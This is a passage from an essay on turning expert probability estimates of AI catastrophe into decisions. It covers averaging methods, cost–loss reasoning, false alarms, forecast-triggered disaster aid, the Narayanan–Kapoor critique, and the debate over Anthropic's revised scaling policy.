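A third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The organiser multiplies the three experts' odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability. This geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%, so the developer would wait. The method makes sense if the experts are judging the same evidence and are as likely to be five times too high as five times too low.

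In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that "means are misleading" when the estimates behind a forecast span several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, but Bates preferred to emphasise that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. Readers disagreed about the averaging. One commenter defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the simple mean.

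A cost–loss decision depends on the expected loss, and in the example most of that loss comes from the one-in-three chance that the true figure is 5%, even though the risk is probably low. The simple mean therefore seems the better default when experts disagree because they see the world differently, and the geometric mean when their differences are mostly noise. AI risk looks more like the first case. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, notes that a follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament traced much of the disagreement about extinction to fundamental differences in worldview. A developer should choose its method before it sees the answers, because otherwise it can pick the average that permits what it already wanted to do.

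### False alarms and misses

In the example, a developer that acts on a false alarm loses 1. If it fails to act on a real danger, it loses 50, which is 49 more than it would have lost by acting. Acting therefore breaks even at 49 false alarms for every real danger it averts, and a developer that acts whenever the risk is just over 2% will seem to have been wrong about 98% of the time.

Some public warnings are worth acting on even though most are false alarms. Roughly 70% of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings have been false alarms in recent years, but sheltering for half an hour is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught outside in a tornado.

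This arithmetic assumes that false alarms don't make the next warning less effective. If a developer pauses several times for no visible reason, its staff may resist the next pause and governments may stop paying attention. If that halves the share of harm a pause can prevent, the probability needed to justify a pause doubles.

### Aid that a weather forecast releases

Humanitarian agencies already release money automatically when a forecast meets a set trigger. In this approach, called forecast-based financing or anticipatory action, an agency agrees in advance on the trigger, the actions to take and the money to pay for them. In July 2020, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund released about $5 million for people along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh before severe floods peaked. Preparations began when a ten-day forecast put the chance of a severe flood above 50%, and the aid was released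 when a five-day forecast showed that the water would pass a set height.

To choose a trigger, agencies first use records of past disasters to work out how severe a flood must be to do serious damage. They then check what the forecasting system would have predicted in earlier years. In a pilot scheme, the Uganda Red Cross set the trigger for each action according to how willing it was to take that action when no flood followed. Handing out water-purification tablets too early costs little, since people can keep them for the next flood, but evacuating a town unnecessarily is expensive.

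Here is an invented record of 50 rainy seasons, ten of which brought a severe flood.

| Forecast chance that releases aid | Times released | Floods caught | Hit rate | False alarms | False alarms as a share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 7 | 70% | 4 | 36% |
| 30% | 20 | 9 | 90% | 11 | 55% |

Lowering the trigger adds nine releases and catches two more floods. By the cost–loss rule, the lower trigger is worthwhile if early aid prevents more than 4.5 times its cost in damage in each flood. An agency that looked only at the 55% of releases that were false alarms might reject the lower trigger even when it would do more good.

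Ten floods are still a small sample, and catching seven of them is compatible with a true hit rate from about 35% to 93%. But the agency can add data from other rivers and correct its trigger as more seasons pass. It also learns each time whether the forecast was right, because handing out cash doesn't change the height of the river.

An AI developer has no past catastrophes to test a trigger against. If it pauses and nothing happens, it can't tell whether the pause prevented a disaster or there was never any danger. It could count hits and false alarms only for smaller, recurring events, such as security breaches.

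### Pausing to find out

A developer often has an option between acting and waiting. Suppose it could run a study that would show which of the three experts is right. The table gives the cost of each policy, excluding the cost of the study.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.2% | If it is 1% | If it is 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.03 |
| Act now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find out, then decide | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 |

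Acting now is only slightly better than waiting, but doing the study first is much better than either. A perfect study would be worth up to 0.47, nearly half the cost of the action. Even a study that flagged the 5% case four times in five and wrongly flagged the others one time in five would be worth about 0.27.

This is why reversible actions can rest on weaker evidence. If holding back a release for a month causes a loss of 0.1 and keeps everyone safe in the meantime, the developer can wait, run the study and then decide, for an average loss of 0.63 plus whatever the study adds. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it paused some work on its Astra model and ran more tests. Delay alone only postpones the harm, so it helps only if someone uses the time to learn something or build a safeguard.

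More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. The developer would wait if the three experts had said 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%, and act if they had said 5%, 10% and 20%, whichever expert was right. Paying for more forecasts makes most sense when credible estimates fall on both sides of the action probability. Even then, asking another dozen colleagues who have read the same research is unlikely to settle the matter, and testing the model may well be a better use of the money.

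A company that holds back a model can still release it next month, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) after publishing them. Even a short hold may become expensive and hard to undo if customers move to a competitor, so the developer should estimate the cost of a hold that lasts longer than planned.

### Rules that can only add caution

Under a one-sided rule, a high forecast can add a safeguard or a delay, but a low one can't remove anything that tests or other rules already require. A forecast that is too high still causes an unnecessary delay, but one that is too low leaves the developer no worse off than it would be without a forecast. Someone who pushes down the price in a thin market, or gives a falsely reassuring survey answer, can block an extra precaution but not cancel an existing one.

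Acting on uncertain probabilities leads to more false alarms, and the risk grows with the number of forecasts. If a developer uses ten independent forecasts and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly above its threshold, the chance that at least one triggers a needless delay is about 40%. Safeguards will also accumulate unless something other than the forecasts can lift them. One solution is to let each precaution expire after, say, 60 days unless tests have confirmed the danger.

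Anthropic's experience gives some idea of the downside of letting doubt alone trigger added protections. In May 2025, the company switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people build chemical or biological weapons was low. No market or panel triggered this decision. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reports that more than nine months later, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial.

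The protections required staff across much of the company to build filters into the systems that serve customers, deal with complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests, and decide who should be exempt. Karnofsky, who advised on this work, believes it made the models harder to trick into helping with such weapons, but is "pretty uncertain" whether the result justified the effort.

A lack of evidence that the risk was high doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. A 1% risk can justify protections if the harm is bad enough, and a trial large enough to confirm a risk that small would be too expensive to run.

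### Can governments use these numbers?

Everything so far assumes that the probability is meaningful. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are not meaningful. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate.

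Forecasters can't estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, because nothing similar has happened. They also have no theory to rely on. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency, but there is no equivalent theory of technological progress or of losing control of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or below.

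They argue that a good track record doesn't help much because it can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better.

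Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by the same kind of calculation roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. The problem is therefore less hopeless than those figures suggest, but nobody has 1,000 resolved questions that resemble an AI catastrophe.

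Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor give less attention to reasons the estimates might be too low because, they say, people who want governments to restrict AI rely on high estimates and should have to defend them.

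Their deeper objection is about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "a forecaster said 10%" isn't one. In their view, the cost–loss rule makes this worse, because with billions of lives at stake even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero seems to justify any measure to prevent it. Pascal's wager applies the same reasoning to belief in God, which it holds to be rational given even a tiny chance of eternal reward.

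Under the cost–loss rule, as L grows, C/L approaches zero and the condition for acting becomes *p* > *d*/*e*. Even with infinite stakes, then, the decision depends on whether the restriction prevents more risk than it adds. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, and forecasters have no better record on that question than on the original one.

Their objection is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects. Their argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to a staff survey about whether a model could replace a researcher, but it would apply directly to a law that halted training when a panel's estimate of extinction risk passed 5%.

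### The replies

Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that critics of these numbers have estimates of their own. Calling a risk "negligible", or saying that a restriction would increase it, is a forecast in words that readers can interpret very differently. Under the cost–loss rule, someone who refuses to spend 1 to prevent a possible loss of 50 is acting as though the risk were below 2%.

This argument works against anyone who decides by weighing expected costs, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Someone may also refuse to act for other reasons, such as doubting that the action would help or that the government has the right to impose it.

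Hickman's other main argument is that giving numbers exposes people's assumptions. In one example, you put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and I put it at 10%. We then consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. You think such an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would raise your extinction estimate to one in a thousand. I think it has an 80% chance and would raise mine only to 10.2%. These numbers show what each of us expects and what would change our minds.

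The example is even better than Hickman intended, because your numbers are inconsistent. You give a 1% chance of an attack and a one in a thousand risk after it. Together these imply a total risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times your stated estimate. Nobody could have found that mistake if you had only called the risk "negligible".

Murray and colleagues also defend quantifying AI risk on the grounds that numbers show where two people disagree. That makes the estimates useful as information, but it doesn't justify a trigger that acts on their average.

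Hickman also points to Metaculus's forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions in both directions. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a changing forecast can be a useful warning, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where there are many comparable events.

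Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay objected that the risk could also be high, and that the policies should be adequate in that case too. Suppose a cheap policy prevents a tenth of the harm. If the risk is 5% and the loss is 50, the expected loss falls only from 2.5 to 2.25. The policy is worth having either way, but it isn't a substitute for stronger measures if the risk is high. In their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor again rejected probability estimates as a basis for policy and favoured making society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

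### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a less direct use of risk estimates. A company would decide how much risk is too much and use that limit to help decide which AI abilities are too dangerous without safeguards. It would then base its decisions about each model mainly on tests for those abilities. They thought limits on risk were more principled than limits on ability but much harder to check reliably. They argued that risk estimates should be used more directly if they improved.

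Anterola and colleagues followed this approach in July 2026. Their estimate of the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks is meant to help set a threshold, and they state that it doesn't determine whether a company may release a model. This lets outsiders examine the estimate before anyone has a particular release to defend, but an error in the estimate will affect every model the company tests until someone revises the threshold.

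Schuett and colleagues' survey of 166 experts supports part of the proposal. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about risk thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds one, the company should scrutinise it further before release | 1.49 |
| They should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| They should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
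| Exceeding one should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |

The experts clearly preferred a closer look to an automatic ban. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended using risk estimates to set capability thresholds, but the experts were more enthusiastic about using them in release decisions.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that a model's abilities alone give an incomplete picture of its risk, and that thresholds should rest on measurable probabilities connected to harm. The criticism is fair, since the danger also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. But SaferAI's experts disagreed most about factors like these, such as the number of attackers, so including them makes a threshold more relevant and less certain.

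### Tripwires after two years of use

Karnofsky's 2024 paper argued for tripwires, which are thresholds based on a model's observed capabilities. They were meant for measures that are expensive or take a long time to prepare. Companies could take cheap precautions without a tripwire, as soon as a risk seemed "even somewhat plausible".

Each dangerous capability would have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might not be dangerous in the real world, but no practical test could then show that it was safe, so the company should assume a strong possibility that it was dangerous.

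By February 2026, Karnofsky had joined Anthropic and led a rewrite of its safety policy that removed an implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Karnofsky now thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross. Companies may spend a long time in a potentially vast "grey zone" where they can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high.

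For a severe enough harm, the action probability will probably fall inside this zone. The burden of proof then determines the outcome, much as the choice of average did with the three experts. Two companies with the same evidence and the same best estimate will make opposite decisions if one acts unless it can show the risk is low and the other waits until it can show the risk is high.

Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause alone, which Karnofsky thought would do little for the public. He said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he is an employee who led the policy change, so he has an interest in defending it. His account is still first-hand evidence that a severe consequence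 can put pressure on a safety assessment, and the same pressure would presumably affect a staff survey or a panel.

Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous.

Writing for GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund (formerly Jonas Schuett) worried that dropping its promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They welcomed the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic now has to explain why it is going ahead.

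Such a report can state a high risk without forcing a pause, which removes one reason to shade the estimate. But Williams and Freund expect that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause less alarm than a pause. They suggest that Anthropic could also require board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. That requirement is a small burden, so under the cost–loss rule even a weak forecast could justify it, and nobody would have much reason to distort the forecast to avoid it.
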